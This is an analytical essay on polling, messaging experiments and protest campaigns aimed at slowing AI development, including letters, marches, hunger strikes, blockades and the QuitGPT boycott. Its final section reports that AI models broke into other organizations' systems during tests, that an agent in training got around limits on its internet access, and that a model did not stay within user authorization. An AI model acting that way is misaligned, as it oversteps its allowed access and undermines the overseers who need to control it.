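Voters who do care about AI also have no obvious party to support. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. That could change if one party took up the issue. Data centers are easier to vote on, because a ballot measure lets people consider them separately from other issues. The nuclear freeze also did much better in ballot measures than in the presidential election that followed.

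### Costs and alternatives

People say they want AI to slow down, but none of these pollsters asked whether they would accept slower economic growth, later medical treatments or a Chinese lead in exchange. Most respondents to the AP-NORC poll also thought it highly important to grow the US economy. Support would probably fall if a pollster mentioned these drawbacks, though it might rise if the same question also mentioned the risks of AI.

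People's use of AI is a reason for some caution about the views they state in surveys. Pew found that the share of US adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, even as about half the country remained more concerned than excited about AI. This suggests that worry alone won't lead many people to join a boycott, but it doesn't show whether they would write to a legislator or march.

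The polls don't show that people prefer a halt to strict regulation, either. In FLI's survey, "slow, heavily regulated" development and regulation like that for pharmaceuticals both had more support than an immediate pause. The pause was among the three most popular approaches for women and for households earning under $50,000, but not for adults as a whole. FLI asked people to rate each approach separately, so we don't know which they would choose if they could have only one. Strict regulation wouldn't necessarily stop development. The pharmaceutical option required extensive testing before deployment, which a company could do while still training more powerful models.

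Both policies would also need someone to enforce them. Pew found that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. In Fox News' December poll, 28% of voters said the technology industry would be the best overseer, 26% said state governments and 24% said Congress. FLI's respondents most often chose international scientific organizations, which would suit PauseAI's plan for an international agency.

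## What experiments show about protest and messaging

Randomized experiments can show whether campaigners changed anyone's mind, which polls can't, but few of them concern AI. Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, sought funding for such experiments in Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. It wrote that there was virtually no empirical research on how to mobilize people around AI governance. A handful of message tests now exist, but no published experiment seems to have compared a peaceful AI march with a blockade or a hunger strike, so the evidence on tactics comes from other movements.

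### Which warnings move people

In a March 2026 trial, Social Change Lab presented 11 arguments about AI's harms to 3,467 British adults and measured how willing they were to act after reading. According to Truthout's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Spreading Globally*, which gives the group's account of the trial, environmental damage did most to make people willing to act and extinction did least. Anger was more closely linked to action than fear was. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, gives index scores of 100 for the environment, 58 for jobs, 38 for damaged relationships and 14 for extinction. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition.

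The scores rank the arguments, but they aren't effect sizes. A score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of readers acted or that the extinction argument failed completely. The petition asked for AI regulation, not a halt, so someone angry about a data center's water use might sign it and have no interest in limits on training runs.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, with 1,063 people in the United States in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, each time choosing the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages. Messages about jobs did best on average, messages about children also did well, and messages about extinction came last. Among people aged 18 to 24, however, extinction ranked fourth of the six themes.

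The study ranked 18 messages without a control group, so all of them might have moved people to act, or none. Each theme was also judged on only three messages. One message, about an AI therapist that left someone doubting what was real, did so badly that it lowered the average for the mental health theme.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because the American one had no environmental theme and the jobs theme did better than the extinction theme in both. Focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues describe may explain why the jobs theme did only moderately well in Britain. People cared a lot about losing work to AI, but often thought it was up to them to retrain, so they didn't see job loss as something to take to a politician.

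Trippenbach and colleagues think warnings of extinction fail because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't relate the danger to anything in their own lives. The anti-nuclear movement of the 1980s seems to count against this theory, since it drew huge crowds over a threat to civilization. Trippenbach's team replies that people then had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many remembered bombed cities from the war. If this is right, a serious AI accident might make extinction easier to campaign on.

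In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments that randomly assigned 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to read headlines about AI catastrophe, present harms or benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which remained the bigger worry. For the general public, at least, this counts against the argument by Bender, Gebru, McMillan-Major and Mitchell (2023) that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms. Legislators and journalists might still be distracted, because they have to choose which hearings to hold or which stories to run.

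The tone of a warning may affect which policy people support. In an experiment with about 1,200 Americans, frightening messages about extinction had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause, while hopeful messages raised support for regulation the most. Hope seems to have helped partly by making people think regulation could work. Groups that want a pause might therefore need different messages from groups that want regulation such as audits.

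Before-and-after studies report bigger changes but are harder to interpret. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) covers 89 people who answered the same questions before and after a talk and debate on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at Harvard in March 2026. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among those new to the topic, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. The respondents had chosen to attend, there was no comparison group, and some may have given the answer they thought the organizers wanted. The last problem is worse in *Effective AI Outreach*, a pilot with 100 participants, because people who have just read a warning can easily guess why they are being asked about their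 level of concern. In that pilot, 79% said that about three minutes of material had made them more concerned.

Campaigners may be able to combine several themes. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups from July and August in which conservatives and liberals registered their reactions to messages about AI. The firm recommends starting with jobs, data centers and children, then moving to the Hugging Face breach, and ending with catastrophe. Focus groups are good for finding promising messages, but it would take a randomized trial to learn whether this order works better than others.

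In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Andrew Ng says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, but he objects to organizations surveying the public to find whatever will turn it against AI. He thinks people already greatly overestimate the environmental damage data centers do. Testing messages isn't dishonest in itself, since a campaigner can choose to test only true claims. But Ng also asks whether a campaign's position is consistent, which is a fair question for a group that worries about extinction but talks to voters about data centers' water use. Such a group could lose its recruits if they later learned its real aim.

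### Agreeing and acting

A message that changes people's attitudes may not change what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbot persuasion on 14,779 people and measured both their attitudes and their actions, such as signing real petitions or giving money to charity. The chatbots had sizable effects on behavior, but there was no evidence that the conversations that changed attitudes most also changed behavior most. Giving people information changed their attitudes, with no sign that it made them act. The study used chatbots and covered varied topics, so the result may not apply to a leaflet about superintelligence. It is still a good reason to be careful with the many AI studies that measure only concern.

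Social Change Lab found a similar gap in a trial about the right to protest. Ostarek, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Messaging strategies to inspire public support for the right to protest*, randomly gave 3,493 British adults either an unrelated text or one of five kinds of argument. They used more than 30 versions of each argument so that the results wouldn't depend on the wording of a single text. All five made people more favorable to protest rights. Only one, which gave examples of protests that had worked, also increased the share of people who clicked through to a petition or a tool for contacting their MP, by 2 percentage points. That argument had the smallest effect on attitudes.

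An effect of two points is small, roughly a dozen people if the six groups were about equal in size, so the experiment needs repeating. The result is plausible, though, because 73% of British people think protest rarely or never makes a difference, and someone who believes that has no reason to take part. This is partly bad news for AI campaigners, because those seeking a pause on training have very few victories to advertise, although opponents of data centers have plenty.

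Photographs of a march may not be the best way to advertise, either. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* describes a test of climate advertisements in which pictures of climate damage did better than pictures of protest. The most effective advertisements combined pictures of damage with a direct instruction to act.

### Disruptive tactics

In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff reported six experiments on movements that included animal rights, opposition to Donald Trump and opposition to abortion. Participants saw accounts of protesters who behaved either moderately or more extremely, for example by blocking a highway or vandalizing property. In all six experiments, people supported a movement less when its protesters used extreme tactics. In five of the six, this reaction also reduced their support for the cause. People thought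 the tactics immoral and felt they had less in common with the protesters, largely regardless of their earlier views on the issue.

Two years later, Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) published a more encouraging result in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*. They ran two experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about climate. Everyone read about the same moderate group, but the researchers varied the tactics and demands of another group in the movement. People supported the moderate group more when the other group used radical tactics such as destroying property, because the moderates looked more reasonable by comparison and were easier to identify with.

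These findings are compatible because they concern support for different things. A blockade can make people dislike the group that carries it out and feel warmer towards a calmer group with similar aims. The evidence on how it affects support for the cause itself is mixed.

Over four days in November 2022, supporters of Just Stop Oil, a British group that opposes new oil and gas projects, stopped traffic on the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing gantries above it. *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (Ostarek et al., 2024) compares YouGov surveys of the same 1,415 people before and after the protest. Support for Friends of the Earth, which was not involved, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth. Support for climate policies did not clearly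 fall.

The blockade was not a randomized experiment, and the UN climate summit in Egypt opened the day before it began, so news from the summit might explain some of the rise. The link with awareness of Just Stop Oil makes that less likely but doesn't rule it out. The rise was also small, at 2.6 points.

Other evidence suggests that protest can hurt its own cause. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Radikaler Protest ist oft zu radikal* describes an experiment with made-up social media posts about road blockades like those of Extinction Rebellion. The posts could turn people away from climate protection because they were polarizing and made the problem seem hopeless. Angry comments under the posts also put people off. British drivers had heard about climate change for decades by 2022, so a blocked motorway was unlikely to change their views on climate change. Opinions about a pause on AI are newer and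 may be easier to change in either direction.

AI groups are also less well known than climate groups. Friends of the Earth had been active in Britain for about 50 years when Just Stop Oil blocked traffic. Someone who sees Stop AI's members blocking an office door has probably never heard of PauseAI, and so has no moderate group to compare them with. They may assume the protesters are typical of people who worry about AI. Until the moderate groups are better known, AI protests will probably produce something closer to the 2020 result than the 2022 one.

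The 2022 experiments also weaken the hope that demanding a ban will make compulsory audits look moderate. Radical tactics increased support for the moderate group but a radical agenda did not, so the best-known experimental evidence for a helpful radical flank does not show that a movement gains more by demanding more. This doesn't refute the Overton argument, which is mostly about politicians, because the experiments measured how ordinary people felt about a group.

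### Using rain to measure a rally

Experiments with short texts can't reproduce a day of rallies across a whole country. Andreas Madestam and colleagues (2013), in *Do Political Protests Matter?*, found a way to study one. The Tea Party, a conservative American movement against taxes and government spending, held rallies in hundreds of places on 15 April 2009, the deadline for filing tax returns. Rain let the researchers separate the effect of a rally from the politics of the place where it happened:

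1. Conservative places tended to have bigger rallies and would have voted Republican anyway. Comparing places with big and small rallies would therefore make the rallies look more powerful than they were.
2. It rained in some counties that day and not in others, and rain kept people at home.
3. Some counties are always wetter than others and may also differ politically. So the researchers compared counties where rain was about equally likely at that time of year. Whether it rained on that particular day was then close to a coin toss.
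4. Rain on one day in April 2009 should have had no influence of its own on an election a year and a half later. If the dry counties then voted differently, the likely reason is that they had bigger rallies.
5. Dividing the difference in votes by the difference in attendance gives the number of votes that each extra protester was worth.

For every 100,000 residents, rainy counties had about 80 fewer protesters and about 1,000 fewer Republican votes in the 2010 midterm elections. That is 12 or 13 votes per protester, and the paper's estimates range from about 7 to 14. Protesters didn't have to win all these votes personally, because places with bigger rallies ended up with stronger local groups, which could keep recruiting until the election. Members of Congress from those districts also voted more conservatively afterwards, so the rallies affected legislative decisions as well as opinions.

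The fourth step is the most open to doubt. Weather affects many things, and if rain that April day changed local politics in some way other than through the rally, the estimate would be wrong. Storms also cover many neighboring counties at once, so the study had fewer independent observations than counties. The researchers found that rainy and dry counties had voted similarly in 2008, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out every other explanation.

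Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) used rainfall to estimate how violent protest affected voting. Riots broke out in more than 100 American cities after Martin Luther King was murdered in April 1968, but they were less likely where it rained. Wasow estimated that the violence moved 1.5% to 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans that November, probably enough to decide a close presidential election.

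Nonviolent protest had the opposite effect. The Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6% to 2.5% in counties near nonviolent Black-led protests. This estimate comes from comparing similar counties rather than from differences in rainfall, so it is somewhat less reliable. Wasow thinks news coverage explains much of the difference. Newspapers wrote about civil rights after peaceful protests, especially when police or mobs attacked the marchers, and about crime and disorder after riots.

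Many of those peaceful protests were disruptive and unpopular. In 1961, 57% of Americans told Gallup that sit-ins and similar protests would hurt Black people's chances of integration. A movement can evidently make progress while most people disapprove of its methods, which the short experiments of 2020 could not detect. But not every blockade is comparable to a sit-in. People who sat at a segregated lunch counter were breaking the rule they objected to, which made their grievance clear. Someone who blocks a road because of superintelligence has to explain the connection, and reporters may leave that explanation out.

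Wasow's finding on violence matters more for AI campaigners. His percentages don't apply to them, because the riots of 1968 were vastly more destructive than anything connected with AI. But violence could still draw attention away from their demands. After the attack on Sam Altman's house, journalists had reason to ask about PauseAI's chat server instead of its proposed treaty.

### From voters to decisions

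A few experiments have tested whether public pressure influences politicians. In *Call Your Legislator*, Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole (2015) randomly chose which Michigan legislators would get calls from constituents in favor of a bill against school bullying. The calls made a legislator about 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill. This is decent evidence for the campaigners' claim that letters and calls can achieve what a briefing can't. But hardly anyone spends money to oppose a bill against bullying, and a legislator who votes against AI companies can expect much more resistance.

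Ruud Wouters and Stefaan Walgrave (2017), in *Demonstrating Power*, showed altered television reports of a demonstration to Belgian politicians. The politicians took the issue more seriously and moved closer to the protesters' position when the crowd was large and its members agreed with one another. This is a problem for coalitions like the one that marched in London in February 2026, because inviting everybody with a grievance against AI makes the crowd bigger but also makes it more obvious that its members want different things. One shared demand might solve this if speakers keep returning to it.

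Turnout is a bigger problem. Hundreds of thousands of people attended the Tea Party rallies, compared with about 300 at the London march. Even at 14 votes per protester, a generous estimate for a different country and cause, that march would have added only about 4,200 votes. The Tea Party also had a party to vote for and friendly coverage from Fox News. Voters worried about AI have no such party, so a successful rally might make people more concerned without changing how they vote.

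The studies come almost entirely from the United States and Europe. Most measure attitudes within minutes or weeks. The rain studies extend to an election, but they measure votes in a single country. These results are a reasonable guide to a fight over a data center, where the decision belongs to elected council members who want to keep their seats. They are a poor guide to how company executives react, since executives aren't elected and there are too few of them for a randomized experiment. They are even less useful for China, whose government doesn't face competitive national elections. Protest in America could still affect China indirectly by making an American president more willing to negotiate, but no experiment has tested that kind of effect.

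Researchers could learn more about AI protests without waiting for a treaty. Social Change Lab could repeat its British trial with a petition for a pause alongside the one for regulation, and show some participants a march and others a blockade. If the October 2026 walkout took place in enough American towns, economists could compare towns where it rained that day with towns where it didn't, as they did for the Tea Party protests, to see whether the walkout changed local votes on data centers. With only a few dozen protesters in many towns, though, the effect would probably be too small to detect.

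## What campaigns aimed at AI companies have achieved

Experiments can't show how executives respond to pressure, so the evidence has to come from what campaigners did and what the companies did next. Campaigners have attracted attention with open letters, street protests and a large boycott, but it is much less clear whether these contributed to the pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in 2026.

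### Open letters

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) letter of March 2023 is the easiest to judge, because it specified which systems companies should stop training (those more powerful than GPT-4) and for how long (at least six months). Seven weeks later Google announced that it was training Gemini. It released Gemini in December and claimed that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most standard tests. On the letter's first anniversary, FLI complained that companies had instead made "vast investments in infrastructure to train ever-more giant AI systems".

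In April 2023 Altman said that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, so for a while the company was doing roughly what FLI wanted. But he also complained that FLI's letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause". OpenAI had only just released GPT-4 and probably had no successor ready to train, so the letter probably wasn't the reason it held off.

FLI's October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* had no deadline. It soon had more than 50,000 signatures, according to the AI Safety Newsletter, but the heads of the leading laboratories didn't sign. About two weeks after FLI published it, Microsoft announced a superintelligence team, which it promised would keep humans in control. The statement got plenty of attention, but it evidently didn't discourage companies from using the word "superintelligence".

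Employees of the AI companies published the letter *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. A copy of the signatory list from 28 July has 1,134 people, 267 of them anonymous, and the programmer Simon Willison reported 1,324 by early August. Amodei and several other Anthropic founders signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, but Altman did not. An article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), contrasted this with 2023, when outsiders led the call for a pause and the central figures at the leading laboratories did not join.

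The organizers got those names partly by asking for less, an approach the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz admired in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. They asked the government to prepare for a slowdown without asking for one now, used "pacing" where earlier campaigners had said "pause", and didn't spell out how bad things could get. This let people who disagreed about nearly everything else sign. According to The Decoder, Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

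Some journalists made the demand sound stronger than it was. CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reported that staff had urged the government to slow AI development. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) described the demand more accurately.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios, so its endorsement was less of a concession than it might appear. Two nonprofits, Encode AI, which campaigns for AI regulation, and Guidelight AI Standards, helped organize the letter. Meta's chief scientist signed it, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued the same day that preaching doom and centralizing control of AI was the greater danger.

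*Pacing the Frontier* didn't commit any company to slow down, but it may have made a later agreement easier. John Schulman, a founder of OpenAI now at the laboratory Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that the letter "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. This is useful if each laboratory would slow down as long as it expected the others to. An executive who privately wants to slow down now has better reason to think that people at rival companies want the same.

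### Marches

PauseAI began in 2023 with small protests outside company offices. PauseAI (2026) described the London march of February 2026 as the largest ever protest specifically about AI. The marchers wanted the heads of AI companies to publicly support a pause. PauseAI UK says that it and Pull the Plug, then only a few months old, were represented in equal numbers, so each accounted for about half the crowd. PauseAI's share alone would have been several times larger than the few dozen people at its protest the previous summer.

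Nearly 200 people joined Stop the AI Race's march in San Francisco in March 2026, according to Trazzi. Estimates of turnout at its July march there range from just over 200 (Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*, citing the San Francisco Chronicle) to about 400 (Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'*, 2026). The German site rf-news' *San Francisco* estimates about 350 and reports that police closed streets for the marchers, whereas earlier protests outside OpenAI had ended in arrests.

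The next two events in the city were much smaller. Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026) reported "dozens" of protesters on 17 September. On 20 October, about two dozen people stood outside OpenAI's office as part of Irreplaceable's walkout across 50 US cities and college campuses, according to KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026). On 14 November, by the organizer's count, about 150 people marched in San Francisco and about 100 in Paris. Other rallies were planned in Montreal, Berlin and elsewhere, and La Nación's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera* gives a total of about 20 cities.

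The two small events took place on weekdays and the bigger ones on Saturdays, so it is fairer to compare only the Saturdays. Saturday turnout in San Francisco was nearly 200 in March, between 200 and 400 in July, and 150 in November. The movement reached more cities over the year but didn't grow in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, even though the most alarming news about AI came between the July and November marches. Katia Bravo, a Berkeley student quoted in Enikos' *«Stop The AI Race»*, wasn't discouraged and said that even if people hear the movement as a whisper, enough people whispering together make a lot of noise.

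Marchers might influence a company by embarrassing its executives, prompting journalists to ask difficult questions, or appealing to its staff. At the September march they called on employees of OpenAI and Anthropic to quit. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had resigned about a week earlier, warning that AI could kill everyone, so that appeal can't have caused his resignation. Protesters may have more influence on people who are still choosing a career. An AI researcher from Johns Hopkins University who joined the July march told the Chronicle that demonstrations alone might not be enough, but could motivate people to contact their representatives.

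### Hunger strikes and blockades

On 1 September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, one of Stop AI's founders, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. Trazzi and Denys Sheremet began one outside Google DeepMind's London office a few days later. Trazzi fainted and ended his strike within about a week on the advice of two doctors, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers on two continents call for an end to AI* (2025). Reichstadter lasted 30 days on water, vitamins and electrolytes.

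Three men went on hunger strike with almost no budget and got coverage in Business Insider, Futurism and The Verge. But *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor DeepMind responded. A hunger strike works best when the target would be blamed for a death, as a government would be for a prisoner's, or when a large public is watching. Anthropic could wait, because it was not responsible for the strikers and few people outside the field knew about the strike. The strike did help to start Stop the AI Race, which Trazzi, one of the strikers, went on to found.

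Stop AI's blockades have done more harm to the protesters than to OpenAI. On 22 February 2025, members chained and padlocked the company's front doors and sat down in front of them, and police cut the chains. One protester, retired teacher Wynd Kaufmyn, went on trial in 2026, and CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco* reports that the jury found her guilty of trespassing and three other charges. The judge dismissed the charge of interfering with a business and sentenced her to 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. He also ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters.

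Her trial gave Stop AI a second round of publicity. The computer scientist Stuart Russell testified for the defense, and supporters called her the first person to go to jail for an AI protest. In NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail Tells OpenAI, Anthropic And Meta*, the AI researcher David Krueger says she could go down in history as "the Rosa Parks of AI risk", but that seems unlikely so far. About 20 people came to the press conference where Stop AI announced her sentence, and Gazetteer SF reported the group had struggled to gain traction in San Francisco. Kaufmyn now wants to focus on the city's supervisors, because they are "the ones that need to stop those companies".

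Others have continued to target offices. In August 2026 police removed 13 students who had occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*). OpenAI doesn't seem to have changed anything in response.

In November 2025 Stop AI expelled Sam Kirchner, its other founder. The group said he had made statements renouncing nonviolence and had assaulted a member who stopped him from trying to buy weapons. It warned the police and AI companies that he might be dangerous, and OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. No attack followed, and Kirchner was still missing in July 2026.

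Stop AI acted responsibly by warning people, but weeks of coverage still focused on a possible attack on OpenAI instead of the group's demands. PauseAI's American branch, which told Transformer that it hadn't worked with Stop AI since that group began, also faced questions, and more followed after the attack on Altman's house in April. In Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026), Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, warned that it is easy to confuse people who want a pause with people who want to destroy technology by force. AI companies' lawyers and lobbyists have an incentive to encourage that confusion.

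### Recruits after the summer of 2026

PauseAI's recruitment figures are the clearest sign of growth. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, a repost of a Guardian report from around the start of October 2026, says that volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after the Hugging Face breach, then reached 681 in the week of Coxon's warning. PauseAI held protests in Paris, London and Berlin that same week. Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI UK, said handing out leaflets outside a London Underground station had never been so easy, because people kept coming up to talk.

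The sudden increases coincided with bad news about AI, so the news probably caused most of them. For example, a 28-year-old bartender named Emma joined Pull the Plug after hearing about the breach and then about Coxon. PauseAI contributed by already having a website, a leaflet and a protest to invite people to. This is roughly what a group hopes for when it prepares for accidents.

It isn't yet clear how much these recruits will do. Signing up takes a minute, and the November marches weren't noticeably bigger than those in spring and early summer. PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, said many volunteers had suddenly decided to give far more time, but he didn't provide a figure. The number of volunteers still active after six months would be a much better measure than the number who joined in one frightening week.

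Pull the Plug is smaller, with about 300 members, and more confrontational. One of its members stood on a chair at an AI conference in London and told the audience that, at best, the men in charge of the technology were completely incompetent. The speech got 153,000 likes on Instagram. Emma and others later disrupted a dinner where an Nvidia executive was due to speak. Fournes thinks direct action is "extremely counterproductive" because it lets companies dismiss campaigners as criminals. The 2020 experiments on extreme protest support his worry, but heckling at a dinner is much less extreme than blocking a highway, and the conference speech drew a lot of attention.

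The organizers also said that Pull the Plug's anonymous funder works in the AI industry, as do some funders of other campaigns. So pressure from outside the industry can't always be separated from pressure within it.

### The conditional pause

Stop the AI Race originally demanded that each chief executive promise to pause if the others do. This demand grew out of the hunger strikes, and Trazzi was already asking DeepMind for something similar in September 2025. In January 2026, a Bloomberg journalist asked DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, about a collective pause, and he answered "I think so". Stop the AI Race cites this exchange on its website.

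Hassabis may well have meant it. By July he was proposing an international body to set standards for new models, which Huxiu describes as able to put the brakes on the whole industry if necessary. But a three-word answer to a journalist isn't a commitment, and he didn't explain how he would know that the others had stopped or how long he would wait before starting again. Trazzi deserves some credit for the answer if the strike outside Hassabis's office prompted the journalist's question, but there is no evidence either way.

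Amodei said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that same month that he would also prefer slower progress, but that an enforceable agreement with foreign adversaries would be very hard to reach. He thought he and Hassabis could work things out between themselves if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China. Trazzi's demand for "every other major lab in the world" is harder to meet than it sounds, probably because it includes Chinese labs.

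In September Amodei went further in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps: laboratories would let independent evaluators work inside them, the industry would coordinate on the pace of progress, and governments would cooperate globally. Anthropic committed only to the first, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators would make it easier to check whether a company had paused, so they might help with the other two steps. But they don't slow anything down by themselves, and the essay didn't contain the promise the marchers wanted.

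Competition law gives executives another reason for caution. Altman said in July that a slowdown had to avoid looking like "collusion among the frontier labs", The Straits Times reported. If rival companies agree to hold back a product, they may break US antitrust law, and a regulator might treat a public offer to stop if others do as an invitation to collude. A government could remove this obstacle by supervising the agreement or granting an exemption. Asking the government to go first also suits a company that would rather not stop, and outsiders can't easily tell whether legal risk or reluctance is the stronger motive.

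By September, Trazzi was saying that industry leaders had asked Washington for regulation without success. The White House chose a voluntary accord instead. His group's demand for a US-China treaty in November makes sense as a response. Zack Davis, a former software engineer who was at the San Francisco march, told reporters that OpenAI gets ahead if only Anthropic slows down, and China gets ahead if only the United States does.

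Trazzi's original demand was useful because a journalist could put it to an executive as a yes-or-no question. It has drawn friendlier statements than a demand for an immediate halt would have. But none of the chief executives seems to have made the promise in the form he asked for, even though he designed it to be easy to make.

### QuitGPT

QuitGPT began early in 2026 as a boycott of ChatGPT, partly over a large donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a political committee that supports Donald Trump. It grew very quickly at the end of February, when OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon, whose terms Anthropic had just refused. A few days later, protesters outside OpenAI's headquarters chanted against a "robot war" and a surveillance state. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* described the backlash as growing but its politics as "still half-formed".

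The organizers claimed 2.5 million participants. That total doesn't show how many customers OpenAI lost, because it includes people who pledged to leave ChatGPT or shared the campaign on social media, as well as those who cancelled a subscription, and it may count the same person more than once.

Data from outside the campaign suggest that users did move away from ChatGPT, at least briefly. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that on 28 February Americans deleted the ChatGPT app at roughly four times the rate of the day before. Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, reached the top of Apple's US chart of free apps that weekend. But deleting an app doesn't cancel a subscription, and users can quickly reinstall the app.

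Even the full 2.5 million would have been a small loss. OpenAI had just reported 900 million weekly users, about 50 million of them paying subscribers. If the boycotters were typical users, about 140,000 of them were paying. At $20 a month each, OpenAI would lose about $33 million a year, or less than 0.2% of the $20 billion annual revenue rate it had reported for 2025. Boycotters may have been more likely to pay than the average user, but even if all 2.5 million had been paying, the loss would have been $600 million a year, or about 3%.

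Revenue is a better measure of the boycott's effect than user numbers, because most users pay nothing. The Business Times reported that OpenAI's annual revenue rate had passed $40 billion by August 2026. Sales to businesses may account for much of that growth, so the boycott might have reduced consumer subscriptions, but not by enough to stop the company from growing.

The organizers also pointed users to rival chatbots, some of them made by companies racing OpenAI. Someone who moves a subscription from ChatGPT to Claude takes $20 a month from one frontier lab and gives it to another. This is a sensible way to punish OpenAI for its political donations or military contracts, but it does nothing to slow AI development and might speed up a competitor.

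If QuitGPT had any effect on a company's decisions, it was probably on the Pentagon deal. Within days, Altman admitted that the agreement had looked opportunistic and sloppy, and OpenAI, while keeping the contract, added language against using its systems for domestic surveillance of Americans. The change matched the complaints and came while users were leaving. But employees at OpenAI and Google had also objected in public, and lawyers had criticized the original wording.

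A boycott like this might be more useful if the laboratories ever agreed to pause. Users have shown that they can switch to a rival within a weekend, so they could quickly penalize a laboratory that broke the agreement. In the two-developer game, this kind of penalty made promises worth keeping.

### Why OpenAI and Anthropic paused

From July 2026 the companies began to do some of what campaigners had asked for, but not for the campaigners' reasons. The table lists the pauses that followed security incidents. Its sources are OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, and reports by The Straits Times, Axios, the Press Trust of India and Reuters, all from 2026.

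| When it became public | Company | What it stopped | Reason or background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 July | OpenAI | Its own testing | Improving the isolation of test systems after the Hugging Face breach |
| 18 August | OpenAI | One kind of training on its latest models, for two weeks; its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August | Tighter controls after the breach |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests, and riskier training environments for several weeks | Its models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests |
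| By 25 September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | An agent in training had got around limits on its internet access |
| 28 September | OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model didn't reliably stay within what users had authorized |

The incidents explain these decisions best. Each pause came soon after something had gone wrong and mostly covered the kind of work involved. The companies stopped tool use, certain tests and certain training environments, whereas FLI and PauseAI want to limit how powerful models can be. OpenAI also planned to resume once it was confident in its safeguards, without waiting for a treaty.

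A comparison with Google DeepMind supports this explanation. Protesters have marched on OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, and two of the three hunger strikers sat outside DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work after their models had broken into other organizations' systems, but DeepMind doesn't seem to have announced a similar pause. If protest had been the main cause, DeepMind should have been at least as likely to pause.

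Still, OpenAI could have repaired its test environment and carried on training. The Straits Times noted that models had escaped their developers' control before, without such a reaction. This incident was more serious, but a pause may also have seemed more acceptable than it would have a few years earlier.

Employees may be able to influence AI companies because they work on the systems and are hard to replace if too many leave. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits safety researchers inside the laboratories with winning substantial computing power for work on alignment. Such gains may not last. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a team working on superintelligence, but it broke up the team within a year. OpenAI must have decided on its pause in testing before the letter *Pacing the Frontier* came out, because Altman discussed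 the pause in an interview published the same day. The letter could still have influenced the later pauses, and the worries that led people to sign it may have influenced all of them.

Governments had some influence too. Earlier in 2026 the US government had cited national security to block new models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and both companies voluntarily held them back until it reversed its decision, so they knew officials could interfere with a launch. By September the Senate and the Federal Trade Commission were also investigating, which gave the companies good reason to look careful. But President Trump was by then openly against slowing AI down, so the companies can't have paused in September to please the White House.

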